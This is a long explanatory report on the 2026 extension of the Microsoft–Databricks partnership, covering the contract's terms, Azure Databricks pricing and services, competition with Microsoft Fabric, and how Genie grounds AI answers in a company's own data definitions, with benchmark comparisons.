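# The extension of the Microsoft–Databricks partnership into the 2030s

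## What the two companies announced

On July 23, 2026, Microsoft and the data company Databricks extended their nearly ten-year-old partnership into the 2030s. Databricks will run more of its own business on Microsoft's cloud and use more of the processors Microsoft designs for that cloud. Microsoft will keep building Databricks' AI tools into products such as Teams and Power BI. The stated aim is to help companies base AI on their own data and definitions, so that an AI asked about last month's revenue gives the same figure the finance department would.

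Microsoft makes Windows and the Office programs, but much of its growth now comes from Azure, its cloud, which rents out computing, storage and software. The company's revenue was $331.8 billion in the fiscal year that ended in June 2026. *Microsoft’s cloud just hit a new milestone* (Gerut, 2026) reported that Azure brought in more than $100 billion of that, 41% more than the year before. Azure ranks behind Amazon Web Services among cloud providers.

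Databricks, based in San Francisco, is much smaller than Microsoft and growing faster. Its founders created Apache Spark, a free program that processes very large data sets across many computers, before starting the company in 2013, according to 许's profile on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, *10年，1百万美元到70亿美元ARR！“当红炸子鸡”Databrick讲述“企业级AI的核心护城河*. Databricks sells one platform for storing data, analyzing it and training AI models, tasks for which companies tend to use separate systems. By its own count, more than 20,000 organizations use the platform, and its yearly revenue, projected from recent sales, had passed $7 billion by August 2026, according to *Databricks Closes $5 Billion Round at $190 Billion Valuation* (Stanciuc, 2026).

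The Databricks platform runs on the clouds of Microsoft, Google and Amazon, and customers pay by use, according to the research firm Sacra. Azure is unusual because Microsoft itself sells and supports the platform there, under the name Azure Databricks. Azure Databricks competes directly with Microsoft's own data platform, Microsoft Fabric, as Snodgrass (2025) pointed out in *Databricks Gets More Azure-Entrenched with Extended Partnership*, a year before the new agreement.

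### The basic notions, in a grocery chain

A grocery chain with 300 shops might have records of every sale, scanned invoices from suppliers, and logs of visits to its website. It could store all this on its own machines on site, or it could use a cloud, renting storage and computing power in a provider's data centers and paying for what it uses.

Unlike the grocer's sales records, its scanned invoices and website logs do not fit neatly into tables. Many companies keep raw files like these in a separate system that their reporting software cannot easily search. A lakehouse holds both the raw files and the structured tables in one place, for use in ordinary analysis and AI. The grocer's analysts could then compare what a supplier charged on the scanned invoices with what the shops earned on the same goods.

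A chain of this size soon has thousands of tables, some of them confidential. A data catalog lists the tables and records who may use each one. It lets a shop manager see that shop's sales figures but not the payroll. Databricks' catalog, Unity Catalog, covers AI models as well as data.

Most employees never look at the tables themselves. They see charts and weekly totals in a reporting tool such as Microsoft's Power BI. Before a chart can show "revenue", somebody has to decide whether to include gift cards and how to treat refunds. According to Microsoft, analysts can write such calculations in Power BI using data in Azure Databricks, and people viewing the resulting report can access that data with their ordinary company sign-in.

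A language model is a program trained on a vast amount of text to continue a text or answer a question. Its training may have covered a great deal about groceries, but not this chain's till records or its rule on gift cards. To work out last month's revenue, the model must be given both. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps, using tools and data. For example, it might check which shops are short of flour, look up the suppliers' current prices and draft an order. An error about the data can then lead to a wrong purchase.

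Three Databricks products matter to the agreement. Genie is an AI assistant that answers questions about a company's data in ordinary language. Genie Ontology holds the business concepts and relationships that Genie uses to interpret the data. Unity AI Gateway gives a company a central place to manage access, usage and cost for models and agents. SiliconANGLE's *Databricks and Microsoft expand Azure partnership into the 2030s* (2026) describes all three similarly.

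### The agreement, clause by clause

Microsoft (2026) and Databricks (2026) described their agreement in a joint press release, published in nearly identical versions. The release mixes promises, plans and descriptions of what customers can already do, often in the same sentence, and the verbs are the best way to tell them apart.

The partnership extends "into the 2030s" in the body of the release but "through the 2030s" in the summary at the top. A contract that ended early in 2030, about three and a half years after the announcement, would satisfy the first wording. The second, read literally, means the end of 2039, more than thirteen years after the announcement. Neither version gives an end date, so the whole text supports only the shorter reading. This was also the second extension in little over a year. Databricks (2025) had announced a "multi-year early extension" in June 2025, also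 without an end date. Customers have some reason to care how long the agreement lasts. Snodgrass wrote that the 2025 extension eased concern about Azure Databricks, given that Microsoft sells a competing product.

The second clause concerns Databricks' own operations. According to the release, Databricks "will deepen its use" of Azure Databricks to run core business operations and to build its unified lakehouse. "Deepen" implies that some of this work already runs there, as does "growing" in the summary. A heading further down is in the present tense, as though Databricks' core operations already ran on Azure Databricks. But Judson Althoff, chief executive of Microsoft's commercial business, refers to a "decision" to run them there, which suggests the move is still to come.

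Reporters interpreted this differently. SiliconANGLE wrote that Databricks "plans to run" core operations on the service, while Quartz wrote that it will. ITPro's *Microsoft and Databricks target AI business context gains in partnership expansion* describes Databricks building a "new" lakehouse, but the release does not use that word. Some evidence outside the release suggests that Databricks was already using its own tools internally. 许 reports that Ron Gabrisko, the company's chief revenue officer, uses Genie to forecast revenue, with an error he puts at 1 to 2%, and to identify customers who may be about to leave. But 许 does not say which cloud Genie runs on in this case. The safest reading is that Databricks has promised to do more on Azure Databricks than before, without disclosing how much, if anything, it already did there.

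The ambiguity matters because Microsoft uses this clause as a sales argument. Althoff says that it gives customers confidence in "a platform proven at enterprise scale". Large buyers look for such signs, and *Databricks deepens Microsoft tie-up into the 2030s* (Tarre, 2026) notes that software suppliers increasingly point to their own internal use to reassure them. If Databricks had run work on the service for years, that would be decent evidence that the service copes, but a decision to move work there shows only that Databricks expects it to.

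The clause on processors is the clearest of the four. Azure Cobalt is Microsoft's own line of general-purpose processors, based on designs by the British company Arm. Databricks already uses the first model, Cobalt 100. It commits to using Cobalt more widely and "plans to adopt" the successor, Cobalt 200, for which Microsoft advertises up to 50% better performance. The release gives no date for adopting the newer chip.

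Microsoft's side of the bargain is to "continue integrating" Databricks' platform across its products. The release names eleven products or product groups, from the sign-in service Microsoft Entra to Power BI, Teams and Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant. It describes Genie and Unity AI Gateway as "deeply integrated" with them, in the present tense. For Genie this is largely accurate. Microsoft's *Azure Databricks delivers proven business value* (2026), a blog post first published on July 15 and updated in August, lists links that customers can already use:

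- People can put questions to Genie from inside Teams, Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Cowork, the last of these a recent addition.
- Genie connects to Copilot Studio and Microsoft Foundry, two Microsoft products for building agents and other AI applications.
- Power BI reads data from Azure Databricks and can now write changes back.
- Azure Databricks can query data in OneLake, the storage layer of Microsoft Fabric, without copying it first.

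That post does not mention Unity AI Gateway, although Ali Ghodsi, co-founder and chief executive of Databricks, names it alongside Genie as "deeply integrated across Microsoft's products". The post may simply have left it out, but the release gives no example of what the gateway does inside Teams or Power BI. The release also announces no new integration for either tool, and Microsoft has promised only to continue work that was already under way.

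### The missing terms

The release contains no sum of money, neither a price for the Azure services that Databricks will use nor a minimum that Databricks has agreed to spend, though long cloud contracts often include one. Gerut reported that Microsoft's signed customer agreements that had not yet turned into revenue totaled $678 billion at the end of June 2026. That total does not show what Databricks has promised.

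The companies also did not say how much work will move. "Core business operations and analytics" could mean billing, payroll and every internal report, or just a few large systems. Outsiders will not be able to tell whether Databricks has kept its word unless they know what share of its computing runs on Azure now and what share it expects to run there later.

The release does not cover exclusivity either. Databricks evidently remains free to sell its platform elsewhere, since *Microsoft and Databricks Extend Partnership Into the 2030s as Enterprise AI Battle* (Allen, 2026) lists Google Cloud and the software company Salesforce among Databricks's closest allies. The companies have not said whether Databricks may also run its own core operations on a rival cloud. They have not published exit terms, so customers cannot see what would happen to Azure Databricks if one side wanted to leave early.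 They have also given no delivery dates for the further integrations.

Press coverage did not fill these gaps. The reports by Quartz, SiliconANGLE, ITPro, Tarre and Allen restate the release on all these points. Quartz cites Reuters, but only for Databricks' valuation. Quartz also reports two other Microsoft deals from the same week. On Monday Microsoft agreed to install AI systems from the chipmaker AMD in Azure, and on Tuesday it pledged billions toward data centers for the French AI company Mistral.

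Companies in commercial partnerships often don't disclose the size of their agreements, and the omission does not suggest that this contract is weak. It may well include a large spending commitment, but readers must judge the agreement by its direction without knowing its size.

### The problem the companies say they are solving

According to the release, companies want AI that understands how their own business works, but most have trouble giving it reliable information about the business, applying the same rules to every model and agent, and keeping spending down. The grocery chain could run into all three problems in a single week. Its assistant might report a revenue figure that leaves out refunds. Two departments might set up agents under different rules, and one of those agents might be able to read the payroll. An agent might also run the same expensive query every few minutes, which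 the chain would discover only when the bill arrived.

In a statement that closely follows this list, Ghodsi says the integrations help companies "unify their data and ground AI in business knowledge" while managing costs and governance. Althoff predicts more broadly that the next generation of AI will depend on "how effectively organizations turn their unique knowledge into intelligence".

The release gives no survey or other figure to support its claim that "most" companies struggle, but its list matches the way Databricks sells. Gabrisko, who runs the sales organization, sorts customers' worries about AI into context, control, choice and cost, as 许 recounts, and the release uses the same four words for the benefits of the partnership. Gabrisko also argues that models will grow more alike, while a company's data, permissions and definitions will last. Gabrisko presumably hears customers'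 worries firsthand, so the list probably reflects real conversations with buyers, but it also describes a market in which the most valuable thing to own is what Databricks sells.

One of the four words, "choice", is partly at odds with the agreement. Gabrisko uses it partly to mean the freedom to pick a different model for each task, which Azure can provide with its roughly 11,000 models. But Gabrisko also means the freedom to choose among clouds, so that a customer does not become dependent on one supplier, and the main news in the announcement is that Databricks will put more of its own business on a single cloud. The release promises customers "choice" without specifying which kind.

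## Azure Databricks as a Microsoft service

A first-party service is a cloud service that the cloud provider sells as its own, even if another company builds much of it. The label mainly describes whom the customer has a contract with. Azure Databricks customers buy the service from Microsoft, pay Microsoft and go to Microsoft for support. Microsoft's *Privacy & Security Terms* lists both Azure Databricks and Microsoft Fabric among the "Microsoft Azure Core Services".

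Much other outside software reaches Azure customers through a marketplace, an online store where companies sell products under their own names. According to Microsoft, the most common kind of AI product in its marketplace runs in the publisher's own Azure environment, and customers connect to it. A reseller takes the order and often sends the invoice, but it is still selling another company's product, usually on that company's terms. A joint venture is a separate company that two parent companies own together, and Microsoft and Databricks have not announced one to run Azure Databricks.

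Both companies often use the word "native", which is looser than "first-party". Microsoft's *Azure Native ISV Services overview* describes partner products that Microsoft and outside software makers develop and manage together. Customers set them up in Azure's control panel, sign in with their usual company account and get a single bill. An employee might never notice that these aren't first-party services, but the customer buys them through the marketplace.

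The difference can affect a company's budget. The grocery chain might promise to spend $10 million on Azure over three years in return for better terms. Under Microsoft's *Azure Consumption Commitment Benefit*, spending on Azure's own services automatically counts toward the $10 million. A partner's product counts only if Microsoft has marked it as eligible and the customer buys it through the Azure portal. Eligible products count at their full pretax price, so choosing Azure Databricks over one of them would save the chain from having to check eligibility but wouldn't get it a better rate.

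### Who builds, runs and supports it

Microsoft and Databricks built the service together. *Introducing Azure Databricks* (Ghodsi, 2017) describes a year of joint work before the launch. Microsoft says its storage teams helped develop the connectors that move data between Databricks and Azure storage.

Databricks also does at least part of the daily work of running Azure Databricks. Microsoft (2025) lists it among the outside companies that may handle customers' data, and describes its task as "deploying, operating, and troubleshooting Azure Databricks". For this work, Databricks may store or access customer data in six countries, including the United States, Germany and the United Kingdom, but it may not use the data for anything else. NetApp, Red Hat and Redis have the same task for the Azure services based on their software, so the arrangement is unusual but not unique. A bank that buys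 Azure Databricks has a contract with Microsoft, but Databricks' staff may also access its data.

Support has a similar structure. Customers contact Microsoft, though a difficult fault may still need engineers from both companies. Microsoft states that its support plans cover the Azure services it sells, including technology from other companies inside them. At the 2017 launch, David Wyatt, then a Databricks vice president, said that customers would deal with Microsoft directly, with a "Microsoft team" inside Databricks ready to help (*Sparks fly as Databricks buddies up with Microsoft in the cloud*, The Register, 2017).

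Where a customer's data is stored and processed depends on the setup. Microsoft's *High-level architecture* distinguishes the control plane, which contains the web application and management software, from the compute plane, where machines process the data. In the classic setup, those machines and the storage that comes with the workspace are in the customer's Azure subscription, the account through which it rents from Azure. In the serverless setup, the machines run inside the Azure Databricks account, in the same region, behind network barriers that separate customers from one another. A serverless workspace comes with storage that the service manages, although customers can also connect their own.

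The classic setup gives the grocery chain more control over the machines and more work to manage them. Serverless computing removes most of that work, but the chain's sales records then pass through machines outside its own subscription.

### How the charges add up

Azure Databricks usually charges separately for machines and for the Databricks software on them. According to Microsoft's *Azure Databricks pricing*, customers pay for virtual machines, which are rented shares of physical computers, and for Databricks units, or DBUs, which measure processing capability. Each type of machine uses a set number of DBUs per hour, and Microsoft bills by the second. For a job on identical machines, the main charge is:

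cost = hours × number of machines × (machine price per hour + DBUs per hour × price per DBU)

Suppose the chain analyzes its sales every night on ten D8ds v5 machines, each with eight virtual processors and 32 GiB of memory. Each machine uses 2 DBUs an hour, so a three-hour run uses 60 DBUs. Prices vary by region, type of work and contract. If a machine cost 50 cents an hour and a DBU 30 cents, the chain would pay $15 for machines and $18 for DBUs, or $33 a night. Disks, storage and network addresses cost extra.

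Photon, a query engine that speeds up many jobs, can also make them more expensive. In one of Databricks' tools for building data pipelines, it multiplies the DBU rate by 2.9. If the chain's nightly job ran there at the same example prices, Photon would raise the hourly cost from $11 to $22.40, so it would save money only if it cut the running time by more than about 51%.

Serverless computing has no separate charge for machines, though customers still pay for some network use. For database queries, the smallest serverless size uses 4 DBUs an hour and the largest 528, so choosing a larger size than needed can be expensive. UNC School of Medicine's *Quick Billing Model Guide* warns users that charges can vary considerably with the type of work.

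Customers can save up to 37% on DBUs by paying in advance for one or three years. The discount does not cover machines, storage or networking, and unused prepaid units expire at the end of the term. Customers can also reserve machines at a discount under a separate commitment. In workspaces that use extra security features for regulated data, Databricks charges rise by 10% of the list price. Microsoft set October 1, 2026 as the retirement date for the Standard tier, which lacked audit logs and detailed access controls, leaving only Premium.

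"One bill" means that all these charges arrive on one Azure invoice, but estimating what a job will cost still takes some care.

### What "native" means for each connection

Native integration with the sign-in service Entra means that employees log in with their ordinary work account. Databricks says the integration can also create accounts for new users and remove those of people who leave. Once Entra has confirmed a user's identity, Unity Catalog still controls which tables that person may read.

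Databricks can work on files in the customer's own Azure Data Lake Storage, Azure's store for large collections of files, so the grocery chain does not have to transfer its scanned invoices to a separate Databricks system before analyzing them.

Microsoft is less specific about Purview, its tool for cataloging and protecting data across a company. In its July 2026 blog post, Microsoft says that Unity Catalog and Purview together handle governance, but it doesn't explain how they divide the work. A company that uses both still has to decide which tool to use for each rule.

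Fabric's OneLake is the clearest example of Databricks reading data in place. An administrator creates an entry in Unity Catalog that points to data in Fabric, and Databricks copies the metadata (the tables' names and structure) into the catalog. When an analyst runs a query, Databricks' machines read the data directly from OneLake, according to Microsoft. Microsoft's *Enable OneLake catalog federation* specifies that this access is read-only.

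Sharing also works in the other direction. In 2025 the companies introduced "mirroring", which makes Azure Databricks tables available in Fabric. Customers previously had to move or copy the tables to use them in Fabric tools such as Power BI, according to TechTarget's *Microsoft, Databricks simplify synchronizing, sharing data*. Fabric mirrors only the catalog and leaves the data in place. If the grocery chain corrects a sales figure in Databricks, the correction appears in Fabric at once. A new table appears only after Fabric next checks the catalog or somebody refreshes it by hand.

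These features matured at different speeds. Microsoft (2025) promised a preview of reading OneLake data from Databricks by the end of 2025. *Unifying Data and Governance in the Agentic Era* (Gritz, Webb and colleagues, 2026) reports that the feature was generally available by June 2026. That month, Databricks began to let customers store Unity Catalog tables directly in OneLake, but only in beta. A simpler way to publish tables from Databricks to Fabric was still in preview, and the tables remained read-only in Fabric, according to preshah's *Extending interoperability* on Microsoft's Fabric community site.

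When Databricks and Fabric share data, the access rules do not carry over. When mirroring launched, the analyst Sanjeev Mohan told TechTarget that the companies should next bring their access controls together. A year later, customers still had to set up security and governance separately in each tool, according to Collab365's *Azure Databricks tables can now sit in OneLake for Fabric to read* (2026). If the grocery chain hides its payroll from shop managers in Databricks, it needs to check that Fabric hides it too.

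### From the 2017 launch to the 2026 agreement

Microsoft and Databricks launched Azure Databricks as a preview in November 2017, at a Microsoft conference in New York. Until then, customers could get Databricks' platform only on Amazon's cloud. The companies had begun working together about a year earlier, which is why they described the partnership in 2026 as nearly ten years old.

Databricks was small at the time, with about 50 customers in Europe. Wyatt told The Register that security was the most common objection from companies Databricks tried to persuade to move to the cloud, and that Databricks hoped to win more customers in fields such as financial services. Microsoft already had a large sales force and the trust of many such buyers. About 15 customers were using the private preview, and 100 to 150 were using the public preview. The finished service followed in 2018, and Databricks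 now dates its first-party status from that year.

The companies announced an "early" extension of the partnership on June 12, 2025, which suggests that the existing agreement had not yet expired. The announcement promised more connections with Microsoft's products and cited recent ones with Azure AI Foundry, for building AI applications, and Power Platform, for building simple business apps. It also mentioned a coming version of Databricks for users of SAP's business software. It did not commit Databricks to using Azure for its own business.

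| | June 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | "Multi-year", no end date | "Into the 2030s", no end date |
| Databricks' own operations | Not mentioned | More will run on Azure Databricks |
| Microsoft's Cobalt processors | Not mentioned | Wider use, with plans for Cobalt 200 |
| Integrations | Continued work, including AI Foundry and Power Platform | Continued work, with emphasis on Genie and Unity AI Gateway |

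Azure Databricks was already a first-party Microsoft service before 2026. The most important addition that year is Databricks' commitment to become a larger customer of Azure as well as a supplier to it. If Azure Databricks works badly, Databricks' own business will suffer more than before. The "multi-year" agreement signed in 2025 could already have run to 2030, so the newer wording may add many years or very few.

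### Fabric, the rival that Microsoft also sells

Microsoft released Fabric in 2023, five years after Azure Databricks. Both platforms offer a lakehouse, prepare raw data for analysis, run database queries and let data scientists write code in shared notebooks. Both can also work with tables in Delta Lake, an open format. The grocery chain could use either one to compare its suppliers' invoices with its sales.

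Fabric and Databricks differ more in emphasis than in basic functions. Fabric includes OneLake and puts Power BI alongside its other data tools, which is convenient for a company that mainly needs business reports. Databricks is strongest at processing very large amounts of data and building AI models. Snodgrass notes that Fabric also complements Databricks, and a large company may well use Databricks to prepare its data and Fabric to report on it.

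The overlap gave customers reason to worry that Microsoft might steer them toward Fabric or let the quality of Azure Databricks slip. Microsoft earns money from Azure's machines when a customer uses Azure Databricks, but it presumably shares the software revenue with Databricks. It has no such partner to share Fabric's revenue with. The blogger kratosbi recalls in *OneLake Keeps Pulling Fabric and Databricks Closer Together* that people assumed an organization that invested in Fabric would eventually stop using Databricks.

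First-party status offers only partial protection against this. It makes Microsoft responsible for the service, but also gives it much control over how the service is sold and supported. If Microsoft lost interest, a customer could move to Databricks on another cloud, but would need a new contract and have to rebuild its connections to Microsoft's systems.

Snodgrass thought the 2025 extension eased this worry, but wrote only that it "could address some customer concerns". That caution seems right. The extension made it less likely that Azure Databricks would soon disappear, but the announcement did not mention Fabric or promise that Azure Databricks would receive new features or connections to Microsoft's products as quickly as Fabric did.

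The work on data sharing is better evidence of Microsoft's intentions, because it took engineering effort and customers can test the results. Dipti Borkar, the Microsoft vice president in charge of OneLake, told TechTarget that the companies built mirroring because many customers were adopting both platforms. Borkar has an interest in saying so, but kratosbi, who advises large organizations, also finds that they rarely use only one platform. Donald Farmer, an independent analyst, told TechTarget in 2025 that the most useful next step would be to let customers query tables stored elsewhere as though they were local. Databricks can now do much of this with OneLake.

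Microsoft and Databricks still compete despite the closer connections between their products, as a dispute over Power BI showed a few months before the 2026 agreement. These connections may even increase the competition. Once Fabric can read a company's Databricks tables without copying them, the company can easily try Fabric for a new report, and may later move more of its analysis there. It can also use Databricks to analyze data it keeps in OneLake. For now, Fabric can read tables that Databricks manages but can't change them, so a company still needs Databricks to do that.

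## Grounding AI in a company's own data

Once Fabric or Databricks can read a company's tables, an AI model can read them too, but the tables alone rarely show what the company means by its own terms. Grounding means giving the model the relevant data and definitions when somebody asks a question, so that it bases its answer on them rather than on what it learned in training. To answer a grocery chain's question "Which customers did we lose last quarter?", a model needs the chain's sales records, a rule for when a customer counts as lost, and the dates of the quarter.

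Unlike grounding, training a model on company data changes the model itself. If the chain continued a general model's training on five years of reports, the model might learn the company's vocabulary, but it would have no data on last week's sales until the next round of training. It might also reveal payroll figures to a shop manager, because a trained model has no separate list of who may see which fact. Grounding fetches the data when somebody asks, so if the finance department changes the refund rule on Monday, Tuesday's answers can follow it.

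Document search is a form of grounding, and it is enough for many questions. Software finds passages that resemble the question and adds them to the model's input, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. This works for "What is our returns policy?" because the answer is already in a document. It works less well for "Which customers did we lose last quarter?" because no document lists them. The search might find a memo that defines a lost customer, but the model would still have to work out which tables and columns the memo refers to, then calculate the list.

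*UniDataAgent* (2026) compared document search with an ontology-based method on 40 real business questions. An ontology describes business concepts and how they relate, and this one also linked each concept to its data and the rules for calculating it. Document search answered 29 questions correctly, and the ontology-based method answered 38. Seven of the nine extra correct answers came from questions that compared every region or combined several metrics. On the 22 questions that mainly required identifying the right metric, group or period, the scores were close, at 18 and 20. The test was small, and the system's own developers ran it.

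A company can also ground answers by pasting definitions into the prompt, the text that a user or program gives a model. A page or two of well-written rules may be enough for a company with few tables. A chain with thousands of tables would need a very long prompt, and the model could miss the one rule that matters. Employees would also end up pasting different versions. A shared store of definitions lets software select the few relevant to a question.

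### One question, step by step

A marketing manager at the chain might type the question about lost customers into Teams. Genie One, a general assistant, can search any data the manager is allowed to see. Alternatively, the team may have pinned a Genie Agent to the channel. This is a narrower assistant that a colleague has set up with chosen tables and instructions.

The message first goes to a central Databricks service, which forwards it to the chain's own Databricks workspace. The central service runs in the East US 2 region even if the workspace is in Europe, though Databricks says that it does not store the question or the answer.

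In the workspace, Genie has to interpret "customers", "lose" and "last quarter". It searches Genie Ontology for snippets, short statements about the business that may relate to these words. One snippet might define a lost customer as a loyalty-card holder who bought something in one quarter and nothing in the next. Snippets can also name the best source for a topic, such as the marketing department's loyalty table rather than an old copy of it. According to Databricks' *Genie Ontology*, Genie ranks the relevant snippets, resolves conflicts among them and uses only sources that the person asking is allowed to see.

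Genie then writes a query in SQL, the standard language for getting data out of databases. The query might take every card number in the sales from April to June, remove those that also appear from July to September, and return the rest. It runs under the manager's own access rights, which protects confidential data but can also distort the answer. If Unity Catalog limits the manager to the northern shops, a customer who has switched to a southern shop will be counted as lost.

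The answer appears in Teams with its sources and an image of any chart. By default, everyone in a channel sees the reply, including colleagues who could not have run the query themselves, so a confidential question is better asked in a direct message. An administrator can also make all replies private.

### When nobody has defined "lost"

Without a definition of "lost customer", every one of these steps can work and the answer can still be wrong. Suppose 18,000 card holders bought something in the spring and nothing in the summer, 7,000 have bought nothing for six months, and 900 closed their accounts over the summer. Each group could count as lost customers, and a query for any of them would run without an error. The marketing manager might then send 18,000 discount vouchers, many of them to people who had just been away.

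A language model can write a valid query that answers a different question from the one the user asked, and the user gets no warning. *Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics* (Rumiantsau and Fokeev, 2026) calls this a "silent hallucination".

A careful analyst would ask which group the manager meant. *GROUND* (2026) tests AI systems for this habit with 100 questions, each with an expected behavior. The system should ask what the user means if a request is ambiguous, and refuse if the request concerns a metric that nobody has approved. For example, it should refuse a request for "customer lifetime value by dealer" because the company in the test has never defined customer lifetime value.

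Databricks promises less, saying only that Genie "might ask you for clarification" if it can't resolve a conflict between sources. It does not say what happens when there is no definition at all. Genie could find an analyst's old query with a column called "lost" and adopt its rule, which may be the company's usual one or a single analyst's experiment. If the manager opens the sources attached to the answer, they would help show which it is.

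### What Genie Ontology contains and who checks it

The rule for "lost" belongs in a semantic layer, the shared definitions that turn raw tables into business terms. *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026), a survey of methods for turning questions into database queries, describes a semantic layer as a formal mapping between the concepts people use and the way a database stores them. The model can then choose from an agreed list of terms, and the mapping supplies the tables and calculations. Adapted to the grocery chain, the typical contents that Rumiantsau and Fokeev list would include:

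- Sources: questions about online orders use the web-shop table, and questions about all sales use the combined one.
- Formulas: revenue excludes gift cards until customers spend them.
- Relationships: each shop belongs to one region.
- Quirks: the stock table holds a new count every day, so adding up a week's rows would count the same flour seven times.
- Ambiguous words: "region" means where the shop is, even if the customer lives elsewhere.

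Products differ in how firmly they apply such rules. Some give the model the definitions as text, which it can misapply. Others let the model specify "revenue by region" and leave the calculation to ordinary software. *A Semantic-Layer-Mediated Agent for Natural Language to SQL over Heterogeneous Enterprise Databases* (Kim and Khoeurn, 2026) describes a system of the second kind, in which the model writes a short request in business terms and a program converts it into SQL by fixed rules. The model can still choose the wrong metric, but it has much less opportunity to get the formula wrong.

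Genie Ontology contains both what Databricks calls "modeled knowledge", which employees write or approve, and "learned knowledge", which Genie extracts by itself from dashboards, past queries and Genie Agents. Modeled knowledge includes metric views, which store formulas for measures such as revenue, as well as pages that explain key terms and marks that certify trusted tables. Companies can also add definitions from other reporting tools, including Power BI, though that feature is still in beta. Genie gives each snippet of learned knowledge an authority score based on its source, its age and how often people use it. If learned and modeled knowledge disagree, the modeled version takes precedence.

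Employees therefore check the modeled knowledge, but Databricks describes no approval step for learned snippets. Nobody can edit a snippet directly, so to correct one, a company has to change the dashboard or query it came from, or write a modeled definition that overrides it. Gritz and colleagues present the lack of manual work as an advantage and credit the ontology with "eliminating AI hallucinations". In its instructions for the Teams app, however, Databricks warns that the app's agents may give inaccurate answers and tells users to verify them before acting. TechTarget also quotes Ghodsi as saying at the company's conference in June, "I'm not going to say we've completely solved context".

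Learned knowledge was also less widely available in July than the agreement suggests. On July 23, Microsoft and Databricks presented Genie Ontology as something customers could use within their existing Microsoft environment, but customers still had to request access to the snippets. Databricks turned the ontology on by default on August 6 and opened snippets to all customers a week later, still as a preview, according to its *AI/BI and Genie One release notes 2026* (2026).

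### Genie in Microsoft's everyday software

Most employees of the grocery chain will never open Databricks, so the companies are bringing Genie into programs people already use. Databricks announced several of these connections at its Data + AI Summit in June 2026, some as early versions. Customers can try a feature in beta or public preview before it reaches general availability, when the supplier considers it ready for normal use.

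| Connection | Status at the June 2026 summit | Later status |
|---|---|---|
| Teams | Beta | Public preview from July 17; no preview label in late November |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | Beta | Still beta in late July |
| Copilot Cowork | "Available today" | Requires setup by an administrator |
| Copilot Studio | Public preview | Still required a preview setting in August |
| Excel add-in | Public preview | Generally available from September 10 |

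Microsoft (2026) dates the beta of the Teams app to June 10, and Databricks' *July 2026* release notes record the public preview six days before the new agreement. In Microsoft 365 Copilot, people choose Genie from a list of agents or type "@Databricks". Databricks still labeled this connection a beta in late July. Customers could use both connections only as test versions when Ghodsi described Genie that month as "deeply integrated across Microsoft's products".

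Copilot Cowork carries out tasks on a user's behalf. Its connection to Databricks is described as "available today", but an administrator must first register it with both Databricks and Microsoft, according to Databricks' *Genie plugin for Microsoft Copilot Cowork*.

*Azure Databricks Genie integration with Copilot Studio and Microsoft Foundry* (Nahar and Webb, 2025) announced the public preview of the Copilot Studio connection in November 2025. Microsoft still labeled it a public preview in June, and by August Databricks was asking customers to turn on a related preview setting. Companies can build their own agent in Copilot Studio and publish it in Teams, which takes more work than installing the Databricks app and requires a license. Microsoft notes that the agent can combine Genie's data with other Microsoft 365 content, whereas the app covers only Databricks data. The grocery chain could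 use the app to list its lost customers, and a Copilot Studio agent to look for complaints that those customers had emailed.

The Excel add-in brings Databricks tables and shared definitions into spreadsheets. According to Databricks' *September 2026* release notes, outside agents such as Claude and ChatGPT can also query Genie through a connection that is now generally available. A company can therefore use its definitions in Genie without choosing Microsoft's Copilot.

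### The case for grounding

The companies argue that general models lack a firm's definitions and that supplying them improves the models' answers. They also argue that Databricks' tools can help keep the definitions correct, and that people will use the answers if they appear in everyday software.

General models lack some definitions, such as the chain's rule on gift cards, and people have the same problem. On BIRD, a 2023 set of test questions about databases, human experts answered 72% correctly without background knowledge and 93% when each question came with a sentence of it, according to Rumiantsau and Fokeev. The same help raised the score of GPT-4, a leading model at the time, from 35% to 55%.

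To some extent, a good model can work out definitions from column names, old queries and documents, and Genie's learned knowledge depends on this. But the easier it becomes for any model to find the definitions, the less a company gains from paying for a separate product that collects them.

### Tests with and without definitions

In a well-known early test from 2023, Sequeda and colleagues asked GPT-4 questions about an insurance company's 199-table database. It answered 16.7% correctly when it wrote queries against the tables directly, and 54.2% when it worked through an ontology of the same data. Rumiantsau and Fokeev collected this result and several later ones, and ran a test of their own.

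| Test | Model or product | Correct without added definitions | Correct with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequeda and colleagues, 2023 | GPT-4 | 16.7% | 54.2% |
| Bayer, 2024 | GPT-4 | 8.3% | 78.3% |
| Syren, 2025 | Genie | 53% | 100% |
| dbt Labs, 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90.0% | 98.2% |
| dbt Labs, 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | 84.1% | 100% |
| Rumiantsau and Fokeev, 2026 | Three models | 45.5–50.5% | 67.7–68.7% |

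Rumiantsau and Fokeev asked three models 100 questions about a sample retailer's data. They first gave the models only the structure of the tables, then added a document of about 4 kilobytes explaining the retailer's measures and conventions. The document raised accuracy by 17 to 23 percentage points, while the choice of model made no significant difference. Even with the document, the models got nearly a third of the questions wrong. Each model had only one attempt per question, whereas a working agent can inspect the data and correct a failed query, so the test may understate what current products can do. Both researchers work at Cube, which sells a semantic layer, but they published their code and data so others can repeat the test.

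dbt Labs, which also sells a semantic layer, reused the insurance questions from 2023 on tables that it had already prepared for analysis. The improvement was smaller because the models did well without the semantic layer. The kind of error also changed. Without the semantic layer, the models tended to fail by giving a wrong number with confidence, and with it they usually failed by declining to answer. For the grocery chain, this could matter more than a few points of accuracy. A refusal costs the marketing manager some time, while a wrong list could cost the chain thousands of vouchers.

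Researchers measured the largest gain on 60 drug-safety questions, using Bayer's internal data. Just giving GPT-4 fewer tables to choose from still left half of its answers wrong, so most of the benefit seems to have come from the document that explained the business. But GPT-4 is now several generations old, and a current model would probably start from a much higher score.

Only Syren's test concerns Genie itself. Genie answered 8 of 15 supply-chain questions correctly at first, 12 after the testers added descriptions of the data, and all 15 after they added full definitions and example queries. Fifteen questions are too few to predict how Genie would do elsewhere, and example queries help most with questions that resemble them.

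Databricks' own evidence is weaker. Databricks (2026) says Genie Ontology makes answers more accurate, faster and cheaper, but this is the company's assessment of its own product. Gabrisko's 1 to 2% error figure also comes from inside Databricks, and it is for revenue forecasts, not answers to employees' questions.

The results consistently favor adding definitions, although several came from software vendors. The gain for a particular company is harder to predict, but the company can measure it, because Databricks lets customers run a set of benchmark questions against a Genie Agent. The chain's analysts could write 50 questions with known answers and rerun them whenever somebody changes a definition.

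### Keeping the definitions correct

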